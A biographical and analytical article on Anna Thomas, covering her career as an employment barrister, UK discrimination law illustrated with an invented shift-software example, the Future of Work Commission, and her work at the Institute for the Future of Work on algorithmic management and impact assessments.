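# Anna Thomas: from employment barrister to founding director of the Institute for the Future of Work

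## Practice as a barrister in employment and equality law

Anna Thomas MBE is a British former barrister and the founding director of the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), an independent research and development institute. She set it up in 2018 with the economist Christopher Pissarides and the engineer Naomi Climer. She has given evidence to a House of Commons committee and argued in The Guardian that spending on automation needs matching investment in people, as IFOW reported in *Human values as well as AI must be at the core*. *Mayor announces tech pioneer Baroness Lane-Fox*, an April 2026 announcement from the Mayor of London, named her deputy chair of a taskforce on AI and jobs.

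Her earlier practice at the Bar is much harder to document. In England and Wales, a barrister is a lawyer who specialises in advocacy in courts and tribunals and in written legal advice. IFOW's *About us* page describes Thomas as a "former employment barrister". The biographical note with her 2026 article for the Bar Council, the profession's representative body, adds that she specialised in employment and equality law at Devereux Chambers, in London, before the Future of Work Commission, the inquiry that took her into policy in 2016.

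Thomas was also appointed counsel to the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the statutory body that promotes and enforces equality law in Great Britain. SCL's *Anna Thomas* (2020), a profile on the website of a technology-law society, mentions the appointment, as do London Tech Week's *Anna Thomas*, the World Economic Forum's *Anna Thomas* and the Institute for the Future of Work's *The team*, all in almost the same words. None gives a date for it. The four biographies probably go back to one text supplied by Thomas or her institute, so the repetition does not corroborate the appointment, though there is no particular reason to doubt it.

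The biographies also don't give her degree, her Inn of Court (one of the four societies that admit barristers), the year she was called to the Bar, the years she spent at Devereux or any case she argued. The nearest thing to a colleague's comment on her legal background is Anne-Marie Imafidon's remark, in *IFOW Founding Director, Anna Thomas, awarded an MBE* (2024), that Thomas brought "her legal expertise" to the policy job. Imafidon was co-chair of IFOW's board at the time.

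A surname alone is not enough to identify her cases in the law reports. 42BR Barristers' *Rebecca Thomas* profiles a different employment barrister with several reported discrimination appeals, and Rosa Thomas of 3PB, another set of chambers, works in the same field. The official notice of the MBE, The Gazette's *Order of the British Empire* (2024), gives the formal name Anna Louise Hossain alongside Anna Thomas, so a careful search needs both. General web searches under the two names turn up no Inn of Court, year of call or reported case that is demonstrably hers.

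### What the work involves

A set of chambers is a group of self-employed barristers who share premises and clerks, the staff who bring in work and negotiate fees. It is not a firm, and two members can appear against each other. Under the "cab-rank rule", barristers must generally take a case in their field from whichever side offers it, if they are available and the fee is proper. Devereux's employment team now acts for both workers and employers, according to the legal directory Chambers and Partners' *Employment*, in disputes over discrimination, whistle-blowing, the minimum wage and the transfer of staff when a business changes hands. This describes the set today and is not evidence of what Thomas did there, but it suggests some caution about inferring who her clients were from her later arguments on behalf of workers.

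Much of the work is written, including advice and pleadings, the documents in which each side sets out its case. Rosa Thomas's profile at 3PB gives a fair sample of the field: a four-day trial for a worker claiming constructive dismissal (resignation caused by an employer's serious breach of contract), a three-day trial for an employer in a whistle-blowing case, advice on how much money an employee had lost, and advice on a maternity discrimination claim that then settled.

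Most such disputes go to an employment tribunal, a specialist body that decides claims between workers and employers, including claims of unfair dismissal, unpaid wages and discrimination. An employment judge presides, in some cases with two lay members who have experience of working life. The tribunal hears witnesses, decides the facts and applies the law. It can award compensation, with no upper limit in discrimination cases. The losing side can appeal to the Employment Appeal Tribunal, but only on a point of law.

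The EHRC is the regulator for the same law. Parliament provided for it in the Equality Act 2006, and it opened in October 2007. It runs inquiries, takes enforcement action against organisations that break equality law, writes codes of practice that tribunals must take into account where relevant, and brings or joins court cases. It has to choose those cases, and Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog revamps strategic litigation policy, names panel of counsel* reported that one consideration under its revised litigation policy is how far a case could help to prevent breaches of human rights law.

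For this work the EHRC instructs outside lawyers from a panel of counsel. Devereux Chambers's *Katya Hosking & Sam Way appointed* describes the panel as preferred suppliers who advise and represent the commission under a framework agreement. The phrase "Counsel to the Equality and Human Rights Commission" in Thomas's biographies most likely means that she was on this panel.

A place on an EHRC panel is a modest professional distinction. After Thomas had left for policy work, a recruitment notice on Contracts Finder (2018), the government's tendering site, invited barristers and other qualified advocates to compete for a four-year term from March 2019. It valued the contract at £0 to £3 million. Garden Court Chambers (2019) announced that 15 of its members had been appointed, and Local Government Lawyer reported that one panel had 81 members. Panel members stay self-employed and wait for instructions,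 so appointment alone does not show whether the EHRC ever sent Thomas a case, or what kind.

If she held the appointment while in practice, it must fall between October 2007 and 2016. An undated notice from Devereux Chambers about its panel members probably dates from those years, because it lists Ingrid Simler as a QC, and Simler became a High Court judge in 2013. The notice mentions ten appointments in its headline and nine in its text, but lists only eight names, none of them Thomas's. Because names are missing and there may have been earlier or later rounds, the notice doesn't establish whether she was appointed.

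### Discrimination under the Equality Act 2010

From October 2010 the main statute in this field was the Equality Act 2010, which brought together the older laws on sex, race, disability and other grounds. It covers nine "protected characteristics". Two of its central ideas are direct and indirect discrimination.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. The tribunal compares the claimant with a real or hypothetical person whose circumstances are the same in every relevant respect except that characteristic. A kind motive is no defence. An employer who keeps women off the night shift out of concern for their safety has still treated them less favourably because of their sex. The employer also cannot argue that the treatment was justified on balance, except in age discrimination cases or under some specific exceptions in the Act.

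Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. The statutory term for the rule is a "provision, criterion or practice", which can include an informal management habit. An employer who admits the disadvantage can still win by showing that the rule is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim", a defence known as objective justification.

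The burden of proof matters a great deal in discrimination claims, since few employers write down that they rejected a candidate for being a woman. In *Employment Case Law Update*, the barrister Craig Ludlow (2019) summarises a Court of Appeal judgment that restated the approach, and quotes Sir Patrick Elias on its two stages. First, the worker must establish facts from which a tribunal, disregarding the employer's explanation, could conclude that discrimination had occurred. If the worker does so, the burden passes to the employer, who loses unless they can show a non-discriminatory reason for the treatment.

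At the first stage, a claimant must show more than a difference in sex and a difference in treatment, which the Court of Appeal held in *Madarassy v Nomura* (2007) shows only that discrimination is possible. A woman who lost a promotion to a man needs something more, such as evidence that she scored higher at interview or that the panel departed from its own procedure for him. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Royal Mail Group v Efobi* (2021) that the initial burden stays with the claimant.

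The division of the burden of proof is easier to see in an indirect discrimination claim, because it follows the parts of the definition. The claimant proves the rule and the disadvantage, and the employer proves the justification.

### An invented example: software that rewards late availability

Suppose a retailer uses software to allocate shifts among 100 men and 100 women. The software gives first choice of shifts to workers who are regularly available late in the evening. Ninety of the men and 60 of the women qualify. One of the other 40 women looks after her children in the evenings. Her weekly hours shrink, and she brings a claim.

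Direct discrimination looks like the wrong claim. The software would treat a man with the same evening availability in the same way, and since 60 women qualify, late availability is not an exact proxy for sex. The answer would be different if the software took a worker's sex as an input and marked women down for it.

To claim indirect discrimination, she must first identify the rule, which here is the priority the software gives to late availability. This can be difficult when workers see only the finished rota, but she can ask the tribunal to order the employer to disclose how the score works.

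Next she must show that the rule puts women at a particular disadvantage. The comparison takes in everyone whose shifts the software allocates, including the people who do well out of it:

| | Qualify | Do not qualify | Share who qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 100 women | 60 | 40 | 60% |

Women are four times as likely as men to miss out (40 in 100 against 10 in 100), a gap of 30 percentage points. If late availability were unrelated to sex, chance would produce a gap this wide between two groups of a hundred only once or twice in a million tries. British law sets no fixed threshold, and tribunals have accepted much smaller differences. In *London Underground v Edwards (No 2)* (1998), all 2,023 male train operators could work a new roster, as could 20 of the 21 women. The Court of Appeal upheld the finding of indirect discrimination in favour of the woman who could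 not.

The claimant does not have to prove why fewer women qualify. The Supreme Court settled that in *Essop v Home Office* (2017), which helps anyone facing a system whose workings nobody has explained. In this example the reason is childcare, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *Dobson v North Cumbria Integrated Care* (2021) that tribunals must take it as known that women bear more of that burden. That does not win the point automatically, because the particular rule must still bear on childcare, as a requirement to be free late in the evening plainly does.

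She must also show that the rule put her personally at that disadvantage, which she does by showing that she was unavailable for late work and lost hours. One of the 60 women who qualified could not bring the claim on the statistics alone. Since January 2024, an amendment to the Act has also covered people who share the disadvantage without sharing the characteristic, so one of the ten men who missed out might be able to claim if childcare kept him from late work in substantially the same way.

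The employer then has to justify the rule. Having enough staff in the shop late in the evening is a legitimate aim, but saving money alone is not. The company will need evidence that the aim is real, such as hourly sales figures and a record of late shifts it could not fill, and must then show that the rule is proportionate. The Discrimination Law Association's *DLA Briefings* (2026), discussing single-sex facilities at work, connects this test with the Supreme Court's decision in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury*: a tribunal has to weigh the merit of the policy's aim against the harm the policy does to other people. The facts there are very different from a dispute over shift rotas, but the weighing is of the same kind.

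The retailer would probably struggle to justify using the score for every shift. Suppose only a fifth of the shifts fall late, yet the software uses late availability to allocate all of them. A woman who could work every morning would then lose morning shifts to someone who can also work late, even though this does nothing to fill the late shifts. The tribunal would want to know why the company did not limit the score to late shifts, pay extra for them, or ask for volunteers. If it had tried those things and the shifts had stayed empty, its case would be much stronger. Employers do win these arguments on appeal. In a case listed by 42BR Barristers, XC Trains successfully challenged a finding that it had indirectly discriminated against a female train driver.

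The retailer must still justify the rule it applies to its own staff even if it bought the software from someone else, and a manager who cannot explain the weighting will struggle to defend it. Lawyers are still working out how such claims would run in practice. In *Episode 5* of a 39 Essex Chambers podcast, on AI and discrimination, Catherine Barnard, a professor of employment law at Cambridge, and the barrister Katherine Apps KC discuss how a claimant could show the elements of a claim, what defences might be available, and who is liable for a contractor's software.

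If the claimant wins, the tribunal can declare her rights, award her compensation and recommend steps to reduce the effect on her. If the employer did not intend to discriminate, the tribunal must consider a declaration and a recommendation before awarding compensation. Since 2015, its recommendations have had to concern only the claimant. The retailer could therefore correct her hours and keep using the score, and the other 39 women would have to bring their own claims.

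## The Future of Work Commission and the founding of the institute, 2016 to 2018

Thomas moved from the Bar into policy in 2016, when she began working on the Future of Work Commission, an independent inquiry into how automation and artificial intelligence would change work in Britain. Tom Watson, then Labour's deputy leader, convened the commission that September, and it reported in December 2017. In 2018 Thomas and two of the commissioners founded the Institute for the Future of Work as a permanent body to continue its work.

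### Who set up the Commission

Thomas and Watson have each written that they set up the Future of Work Commission. In *We Have No Time To Lose In Equipping Britain*, her HuffPost article introducing the new institute, Thomas calls the Commission one "which I set up for Tom Watson MP in 2016". In *Tech doesn’t have to mean a dystopia*, Watson (2017) writes that he "set up and co-chaired" it alongside Helen Mountfield QC, a barrister in public and employment law. He gives Mountfield more of the credit in *Making tech work*, a later article for the Fabian Society, a left-wing think tank, where he says that he set it up "with my colleague".

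The accounts are compatible if "set up" covers different jobs. Watson announced the inquiry in his speech to Labour's conference in Liverpool on 27 September 2016, as IBTimes' *Will a robot take my job?* reported. The Future of Work Commission credits Watson as its convenor and Mountfield as its co-chair on the web page for its report. Thomas ran the policy work. Her HuffPost contributor biography gives her title as Head of Future of Work Policy, and the word "for" in her own sentence suggests she organised the inquiry on Watson's behalf.

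Her role received little news coverage. LabourList's *Rise of the robots will not mean wave of job losses* (2017) and the BBC's *It's time to 'embrace an android' says Labour's deputy leader* both covered the report's launch but don't mention her. That is normal for the staff of a politician's inquiry, but it means almost all the evidence of what she did comes from her and her biographies. She had at least one colleague from the Bar. Brick Court Chambers' *Tim Johnston advises Independent Commission on the Future of Work* (2017) describes Johnston, a barrister there, as a senior analyst to the Commission.

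Accounts differ on when the Commission was created. In May 2020, when IFOW recalled the Commission to discuss the pandemic, its press release *Future of Work Commission to meet in emergency session* put the creation "3 years ago", which would be 2017. The same release quotes Watson giving the year as 2016. Watson is right, and the press officer had probably rounded down from three years and eight months. Any biography that dates the Commission to 2017 is most likely giving the year of its report.

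### Members and evidence

Besides the co-chairs, the first members included the Harvard political philosopher Michael Sandel, the Labour MP Jon Cruddas and Naomi Climer, the first female president of the Institution of Engineering and Technology. By the time of the report, LabourList also listed Christopher Pissarides, a Nobel laureate in economics, Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, and Claire McCarthy, general secretary of the Co-operative Party, which fights elections in alliance with Labour. Watson described the members as experts from academia, industry and the union movement, though none of those LabourList named was a union official.

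On the day of the Commission's first meeting, Watson explained in HuffPost's *Automation Will Affect Us All* how it would gather evidence. The Commission would issue a public call for evidence, with an online consultation open to anyone. It would support new research, work with the London School of Economics (LSE), Oxford and Leicester universities, and bring academics together with unions, business owners and workers. Watson also wanted to examine large questions, such as whether work has moral value in itself and whether the state should pay everyone a basic income.

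How much of this happened is harder to establish, but the Commission certainly used opinion polling. YouGov had surveyed workers for the Labour Party in 2016, with questions that Osborne helped to design, according to LabourList's *Tom Watson pledges commission to tackle inequality amid rise of the robots* (2016). Of those workers, 34% expected more automation to make their jobs less secure and 6% more secure, while 22% expected it to lower their wages and 6% to raise them. *The Future of Work* (Watson, 2018) cites another YouGov finding from the Commission's report, probably from the same poll, that 55% were not confident that the government would support them properly in learning new skills. Polls like this are useful for learning what workers fear, but they don't predict what automation will do.

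### What the Commission concluded

Watson had hoped to publish the report before Labour's 2017 conference, but it did not come out until 11 December. Its best-known finding was that mass unemployment from automation was "highly unlikely". The Commission thought the quality and productivity of jobs were a bigger problem than their number.

TWinFM's *The Future of Work?* (2017) quotes the Commission's reasoning at length from the executive summary. Earlier waves of automation mostly took over routine tasks, which follow rules someone can write down. Many of these tasks were in mid-level jobs, so employment grew at the top and bottom of the labour market and shrank in between, which economists call polarisation. The Commission expected AI to extend automation to non-routine analytical work, which would ease polarisation. But it also expected high-skilled workers to gain further power over low-skilled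 ones, because technology would make high-skilled workers more productive while more people competed for the low-skilled jobs that machines could not do. It warned that without intervention, low-skilled workers, by its estimate 45% of the labour market, risked a severe and lasting fall in wages.

These two predictions are somewhat in tension. If AI can do analytical work, at least some highly skilled people should lose bargaining power too, and the extract does not explain why highly skilled people would still gain as a group.

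The Commission was also worried about insecure work. It counted 5 million self-employed people, 900,000 workers on zero-hours contracts (which guarantee no minimum hours) and 800,000 agency workers. It also thought British employers were investing too little in technology. Watson often said that Britain had too few robots, citing a figure of 33 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, against a world average of 69. But industrial robots are used mainly in factories, and most British workers work elsewhere, so this is a rather weak measure of how far the country lags in technology generally.

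The Commission blamed falling wages and rising inequality on governments' failure to manage technological change. Its members did not necessarily agree with every line, and according to the report's web page, individual commissioners are not responsible for specific facts or recommendations. Pissarides differed on at least one point. According to TWinFM's summary, the Commission thought the scope and pace of the current revolution were "likely to be at least as great" as those of any before it. Six months later, Thomas interviewed him for the new institute in *Sir Christopher Pissarides on a Roadmap for the Future of Work* (2018), and he said there was no hard evidence that this transformation was different in scope or pace. He added that the first two industrial revolutions caused more restructuring of jobs than this one had so far.

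### Good work and the Charter

The recommendations were united by the idea of "good work", which means judging work by its quality, including fair pay, security, dignity and autonomy, and not only by whether a job exists. If a supermarket replaces 100 permanent staff with 100 people on zero-hours contracts, the employment figures stay the same, but most people would say the jobs have got worse. A government that aims for good work has to notice that change.

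The Commission therefore proposed a Charter for Good Work. The BBC reported that it would give extra protection to workers in the gig economy, where people take jobs one at a time, often through an app. Watson described it more broadly in 2018, saying he wanted every Whitehall department to adopt it so that creating good work became a central aim of social and economic policy. On that description, it would have bound ministers and officials, but a courier could not have relied on it in a tribunal. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) later wrote a different document with a similar name, *The Good Work Charter*, which sets out ten principles for employers and policymakers, including equality, dignity, autonomy, wellbeing and learning.

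Watson wanted the government to adopt a job quality index to check progress. The index, from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covers earnings, job security and the working environment. He rejected the objection that better jobs would mean fewer of them, citing the OECD's view that pursuing quality is consistent with high employment. That is reassuring as a general finding, but a particular measure, such as a higher minimum wage in a struggling town, could still reduce employment.

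Several proposals concerned government departments and public bodies. Rutter (2017), in *Labour calls on Whitehall to create cross-departmental ‘Futures Unit’ at DG level*, reported plans for a Futures Unit under a "chief futures officer", who would keep ministers informed about technology and test its uses across departments. The Office for National Statistics and the National Audit Office would track job quality, and the Bank of England would target employment and growth as well as inflation.

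The Commission also wanted an AI curriculum in secondary schools, a lifelong account that people could draw on to retrain, a review of taxes on capital, and spending on research and development equal to 3.5% of national income. That target was well above the OECD average of about 2.4%, though Watson said it matched the average. Even Germany and Japan, which he cited for comparison, spent only around 3%.

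The Commission's recommendations on algorithms were the closest to Thomas's earlier work as an employment barrister. HuffPost's *'Don't Fear Robots, Embrace An Android'* reported that the Commission proposed extending the Equality Act 2010 to give people a right to understand the basis of algorithmic decisions when companies supply goods and services or choose whom to hire. This would have made it easier for a rejected applicant to identify the rule behind an indirect discrimination claim.

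The Commission also wanted to ban algorithmic discrimination based on "unjustified characteristics", which could have extended well beyond the Act's nine protected characteristics. Watson complained to HuffPost about payday lenders that aim their advertising at low-income families, and income is not a protected characteristic. The Commission also proposed a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated processing. The EU had already adopted much the same right in its data protection regulation, which took effect in May 2018.

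The report names only the Commission as its author, so it is unclear how much of this came from Thomas. The Commission's wish to consult the EHRC about training for the people who build AI may reflect her influence, but Mountfield and Johnston were barristers too. Mountfield, quoted in Information Age's *Labour's Tom Watson calls on society to "embrace an android"*, called for "a legal architecture" for good work.

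The Commission's proposal to move towards a single category of worker, with the same employment rights for employees, agency workers and contractors, drew the clearest objection. Tania Bowers of the Association of Professional Staffing Companies, a trade body for recruiters, told TWinFM that many professional contractors neither want nor need such protection. She said the Commission had failed to separate them from vulnerable people whom employers push into false self-employment. The association's members earn their living by placing contractors, but the distinction is real. An engineer who sets her own day rate and a courier who cannot refuse a delivery have very different needs, and a single category would have to meet both.

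### The Taylor Review

The government had received its own report on good work five months earlier, in July 2017, from a review of modern working practices led by Matthew Taylor, head of the Royal Society of Arts. The review's "single overriding ambition" was that all work should be fair and decent, with realistic scope for development and fulfilment, according to the catalogue summary of *Good work* (Taylor, Marsh and colleagues, 2017). Taylor's idea of good work was close to the Commission's. It included rewards, security, training, and some discretion over how to do the job, according to *Good work* (2017), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

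Their remedies differed more. Taylor concentrated on employment practices and the law, and wanted to keep a middle category between employees and the self-employed. The Commission wanted to merge the categories, and also made proposals on tax, schools and research spending. Taylor had much more immediate influence. The UK government's *Good work plan* records that he made 53 recommendations and that ministers accepted the vast majority in February 2018. The Commission was advising from the opposition side, so it had no ministers to adopt its proposals.

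### How independent was it?

The Commission said its report was independent of the Labour Party and did not represent party policy. The BBC likewise reported that Watson had championed the report but the party had not adopted it. The report's tone also differed from that of Labour's leader, Jeremy Corbyn, who had warned earlier in 2017 that new technology had produced "a more rapacious and exploitative form of capitalism".

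But in his article on the day of the Commission's first meeting, Watson wrote that it was essential for Labour to be "the dominant voice in this conversation". He expected the findings to inform Workplace 2020, Labour's review of employment policy, and the industrial strategy of Clive Lewis, the shadow business secretary. His 2018 article about the Commission's work appeared in Renewal, a journal of Labour politics, and ended with a call for a Labour government. Reporters often ignored the disclaimer. HuffPost called the Commission "his party's", and Rutter's headline attributed the recommendations to Labour.

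The Commission was independent in that Labour had neither approved its conclusions nor promised to carry them out, but it was still a Labour politician's project. Its members included other Labour and Co-operative figures, and its evidence included a party poll. The finding that governments were to blame for stagnant wages was also convenient for an opposition party, though that doesn't make it wrong. The Taylor Review also had a party context. Bales, Bogg and Novitz (2017), in *‘Choice’ and ‘voice’ in modern working practices*, trace it partly to the Conservatives' wish to present themselves as the "workers' party".

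### Thomas's case for a permanent institute

Thomas argued for a new body in the HuffPost article, which is undated but refers to events of May 2018. She began with the forecasts of job losses then appearing every few months. She wrote that they disagreed so widely because forecasters used different methods and different thresholds for calling an occupation automatable.

An invented example shows how much the threshold matters. In a group of 1,000 workers, software might be able to do 80% of the tasks in the jobs of 300 workers, 60% for another 400, and 20% for the remaining 300. A forecaster who counts a job as automatable when software can do at least 70% of its tasks would conclude that 30% of the workers are at risk. Lowering the threshold to 50% would raise that figure to 70%. Published estimates have also varied widely. Osborne and the economist Carl Frey estimated in 2013 that 47%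 of American jobs were at high risk, while Melanie Arntz and colleagues, who looked at the tasks within each job for an OECD paper in 2016, put the figure at 9%.

Her second complaint was that the forecasts concentrated on what machines could do and missed most of what people experience at work. Automation had already begun to change retail jobs, and Virgin had just warned call centre staff in Swansea of redundancies, around the time Google demonstrated a voice assistant that sounded human. National estimates gave those workers nothing they could use. She wrote that the debate "leave[s] us paralysed, arguing about numbers in the language of Star Wars".

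Some of the same criticism applied to the Commission. It accepted that automation would affect sectors and regions very differently, but then described national trends. Thomas called it "a good start" and proposed an independent institution that would work in the places most at risk, develop practical remedies with the people affected and take their views to policymakers before decisions were made. She also listed gaps in knowledge, including who was most at risk, how quickly the changes would come and which kinds of support worked.

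The criticism of the forecasts is persuasive. The case for the remedy is weaker, because the article launches an organisation and gives no example of a local pilot that had succeeded where national policy had failed. Local work also can't fully replace forecasting, since researchers in Swansea could learn a lot from call centre staff about redundancy and retraining, but much less about which jobs would disappear next.

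### Founders, trustees and the disruption index

Thomas became the founding director, with Climer and Pissarides as co-chairs. Thomas brought experience of employment law and of running the Commission's policy work. Climer, who had spent most of her career in broadcasting technology at the BBC and Sony, emphasised the founders' networks and the freedom of a small independent body to run experiments.

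Pissarides, a professor at the LSE, had studied employment and unemployment for more than 40 years. He told Thomas in their interview that existing research on the future of work was scattered and often a secondary part of other programmes. He wanted the institute to produce "blueprints and pilots" as well as reports. He also thought policy would matter more than the technology. For instance, taxi drivers might need help to retrain for hospitality, and call centre staff for home care. Society would also have to value those jobs more highly.

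The law firm Fieldfisher announced the first trustees because one of its partners, Graeme Nuttall, was among them. Nuttall specialised in employee ownership and hoped to promote jobs in which workers share ownership of the business. The others were Climer, Pissarides, Mountfield, Nadia Danhash and Anne-Marie Imafidon. IFOW later described Danhash in its publicity as head of the Royal College of Art's innovation arm, and Imafidon had founded Stemettes, which encourages girls into science and technology. Half of the six trustees had served on the Commission. Watson was not a trustee, and by 2020 a Conservative peer, Lord Hodgson, chaired a group of the institute's supporters, which gave it a broader political base than the Commission had.

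Climer announced the institute in a speech at Chatham House, the international affairs institute in London. She set out its areas of work and singled out a planned "disruption index". Beyond measuring job quality, the index would examine how job quality relates to changes in work, productivity and the way employers introduce technology. For example, two towns might have equally good jobs today, while employers in one are bringing in warehouse robots without retraining anyone. A job quality score would rate the towns the same, but the index was meant to show the difference early enough for someone to act.

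Pissarides was to lead the work with Osborne and John Evans, a former head of the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD. In June 2018 he told Thomas that he had begun to map out the programme with her and that it was still at an early stage.

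## Directing the institute and arguing about technology at work, from 2018

Thomas has led the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) since it opened, at first alone and later with Abigail Gilbert, who came from academia and policy. IFOW has used their titles inconsistently. It called Thomas "Founding Director and Co-Director" in June 2024 and "Founding Co-Director" in January 2026. By September 2026 its team page listed Thomas under the board as Founding Director and Gilbert under the staff as Co-Executive Director. The page listed no other executive director, so Thomas probably still shares the management with Gilbert.

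Naomi Climer and Christopher Pissarides chaired the institute in 2020. The board page now lists both as co-founders, eight other people as trustees and Anne-Marie Imafidon as Chair of Trustees. It is unclear from the page whether Climer and Pissarides are still trustees in law. Of the six original trustees, only Imafidon and Graeme Nuttall clearly remain. The newer ones include Sana Khareghani, a former head of the government's Office for AI.

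In May 2020, during the first Covid-19 lockdown, IFOW reconvened the Future of Work Commission by video. Tom Watson said he was "pleased to hand over the reins". Thomas, who had run the policy work for the original inquiry, became co-chair with Helen Mountfield. The new members included the epidemiologist Michael Marmot, Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), and Val Cooke, a shop worker and union representative.

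The commissioners wrote their report in about a month. According to IFOW's summary, *Government should initiate a strategy on future work*, they wanted a national work strategy, a real living wage and other rights for key workers, and wage subsidies for companies that hired people who needed training. They also wanted the government to regulate some services of the largest technology companies as utilities. They left the most expensive idea, an income safety net for people moving out of shrinking industries, to a public dialogue and local pilots.

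Thomas received her MBE in the King's Birthday Honours of June 2024, "For services to Research on the Future of Work". She called it "a huge credit to IFOW and every member of our team". Much of her work has also been advice and advocacy. She has advised the government and its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, including on a review of bias in algorithmic decisions. IFOW provides the secretariat for a cross-party group of parliamentarians on the future of work.

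### Her case on algorithmic management

Algorithmic management is the use of software to allocate, monitor, assess or reward work. In September 2021, Thomas discussed how to curb it on *Reasons to be Cheerful*, the podcast of the Labour politician Ed Miliband and the broadcaster Geoff Lloyd. IFOW (2021) announced the episode without a transcript. Her evidence to four parliamentary committees gives a much fuller account of her views.

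At the first of these hearings, recorded in the Work and Pensions Committee's *DWP's preparations for changes in the world of work* (2020), she introduced herself as "a lawyer by profession" and talked mostly about jobs. She mainly argued that human policy would determine who gained from automation. She also said Britain had no data on the tasks people do at work. Alan Felstead of Cardiff University, sitting beside her, corrected her, saying his own survey had asked workers about more than 40 activities since 1997. She agreed that the survey was important and wished it ran more often than every five years. When the chair asked how soon driverless vehicles would displace driving jobs, Felstead said "Never" and Thomas guessed about five years. Nearly six years later, a TUC witness told MPs that companies were rolling the vehicles out in London. Her guess was therefore better, although drivers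 had not yet lost their jobs on a large scale.

By November 2022 she was talking more about how software affects workers and job applicants. In the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Post-pandemic economic growth* (2022), she described tools that determine who sees a job advert, score applicants on games and personality tests, and search their social media. IFOW had reviewed the software sold to employers for auditing these tools for bias, and found that it rarely specified what it was testing for or how it defined fairness, and often carried over assumptions from the United States.

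She gave no example of such an assumption, but the American "four-fifths rule" is a good one. Under this rule of thumb, a selection method raises concern if one group's pass rate is less than 80% of another's. An auditing tool built around it would have passed the London Underground roster, which the British courts found discriminatory even though 95% of the women could work it.

At the same hearing, the Conservative MP Mark Pawsey challenged her for calling low-paid occupations "vulnerable" to automation and asked why automation should be a bad thing. She conceded that it might not be, and said she had meant only that the jobs were at risk of automation, but added that there was no trend towards good new jobs across the country. Pawsey had a point about the word, because "vulnerable" implies harm and the forecast was only about tasks.

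Her Guardian article of April 2023 came out four days after that committee's report, which had summarised her evidence. She quoted the report on Amazon and Royal Mail, where MPs said AI was creating "anxiety, stress, unhappiness and overwork". She wrote that the problem was automated systems making jobs worse, rather than robots taking them. She also wrote that ChatGPT could take over mundane tasks, and that a system that analysed pupils' data could give teachers more time to teach. But she said employers would have to invest in people as well as tools, and she wanted regulation that made them evaluate the effects on work in advance.

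She made the legal argument for this most fully in July 2023, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights at work*. She said employers were moving from assessing people's performance to assessing who they are and predicting how they will behave. The predictions may depend on a postcode, a voice or a combination of traits, none of which equality law necessarily protects. They also sort people into groups, while the law mostly relies on individual complaints. Workers often can't complain effectively, because the software collects more and more data about them while they learn less about what happens to it.

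This is a strong argument, and the way discrimination claims usually work supports it. In the invented example of the retailer's shift software, a tribunal could correct only the hours of the woman who sued. An employer who had checked the software before using it could have helped all 40 women who missed out.

### How the impact assessment works

Thomas's proposed remedy is an algorithmic impact assessment: a structured check of how a system may affect people, made before and during its use, with steps to reduce harm. She wrote IFOW's *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2023) with Gilbert, Gwendolin Barnard and Stephanie Shier, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, helped to fund it. A government catalogue of AI assurance methods has an entry describing the process, also called IFOW's *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. For the retailer,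 it would go roughly like this:

1. Before buying the software, the retailer asks the supplier how it works and what it takes into account. (A company that builds its own system records its design choices instead.) The retailer learns that late availability counts towards every shift.
2. An auditor tests the system and explains the results clearly enough for workers to scrutinise them. The test shows that far fewer women than men qualify for first choice of shifts.
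3. The retailer decides whether the likely effects justify a full assessment. They do here, because the score affects people's hours and therefore their pay.
4. In the full assessment, managers and workers try to identify the risks in advance. They consider every principle in IFOW's Good Work Charter, and not only discrimination. The staff point out that the score will take morning shifts away from mothers without filling any late ones.
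5. The retailer changes the system to reduce the harm, perhaps by using the score only for late shifts, and records what it did and why.
6. Once the software is running, a workplace forum monitors it. The forum includes the managers who are responsible for complying with the law and representatives of the workforce, and workers can challenge the system there.

The assessment differs from an ordinary audit mainly in the fourth and sixth steps. An auditor could find the gap between men and women from the data alone, but might not know that the late shifts were the only ones the shop had trouble filling.

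IFOW admits that its guidance does not specify how to choose a good technical auditor, which is a serious gap given how poor Thomas found the auditing tools to be. The first step also depends on suppliers answering the questions. IFOW hopes that responsible employers will change the market by asking them, but a small company has little power over a large software supplier. The catalogue entry gives no results from employers who have completed the process. IFOW has also written a version for union representatives, the TUC's *GWAIA*, which should help in workplaces with a union, though most private-sector workers don't have one.

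### Would it burden employers?

When Thomas and Martha Lane-Fox gave evidence together to MPs for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Lane-Fox objected that employers already have enough duties. Lane-Fox, an internet entrepreneur, chairs the London taskforce on which Thomas is deputy, and had just stepped down as president of the British Chambers of Commerce. She said the government should first make better use of existing regulations, and that she was still mindful of small businesses saying "don't make us do more stuff". But she agreed that employers should be open about how they use algorithms.

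Sian McKinley, an employment lawyer at Herbert Smith Freehills, had made a more technical version of the objection to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in 2023. Data protection law already makes organisations assess high-risk uses of personal data before they begin, and she said this duty would often cover an AI impact assessment too. She still wanted binding rules on AI that went further than an assessment, partly so that careless companies could not undercut careful ones.

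Thomas responds to the overlap by arguing that the existing assessment misses too much. IFOW had compared data protection law with the Equality Act and found gaps between them, including on involving the people affected and monitoring a system once it is in use. Not every harm at work is a matter of privacy, either. She proposed her assessment "in the place of" the data protection one, so a company would do one broader check instead of two. This answers the complaint about duplication fairly well, but a company whose software currently needs no assessment would have to start doing one.

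On cost, IFOW replies that the third step spares employers a full assessment when the risks don't justify one, and that bad jobs are expensive anyway because they lead to absence, ill health and staff turnover. McKinley's evidence also suggests that asking questions before buying software is a cheap way for employers to protect themselves, since they are liable if it discriminates.

Thomas was less convincing when Helena Kennedy, a Labour peer, asked whether research suggested that stronger regulation would reduce productivity. "The short answer is no," Thomas said, but she added that there was "nothing on causation". She cited a survey that found better results at companies that informed and consulted their staff. But most of those companies chose to consult, and they may have been better managed, so the survey can't show what would happen if the law forced a badly managed company to do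 the same.

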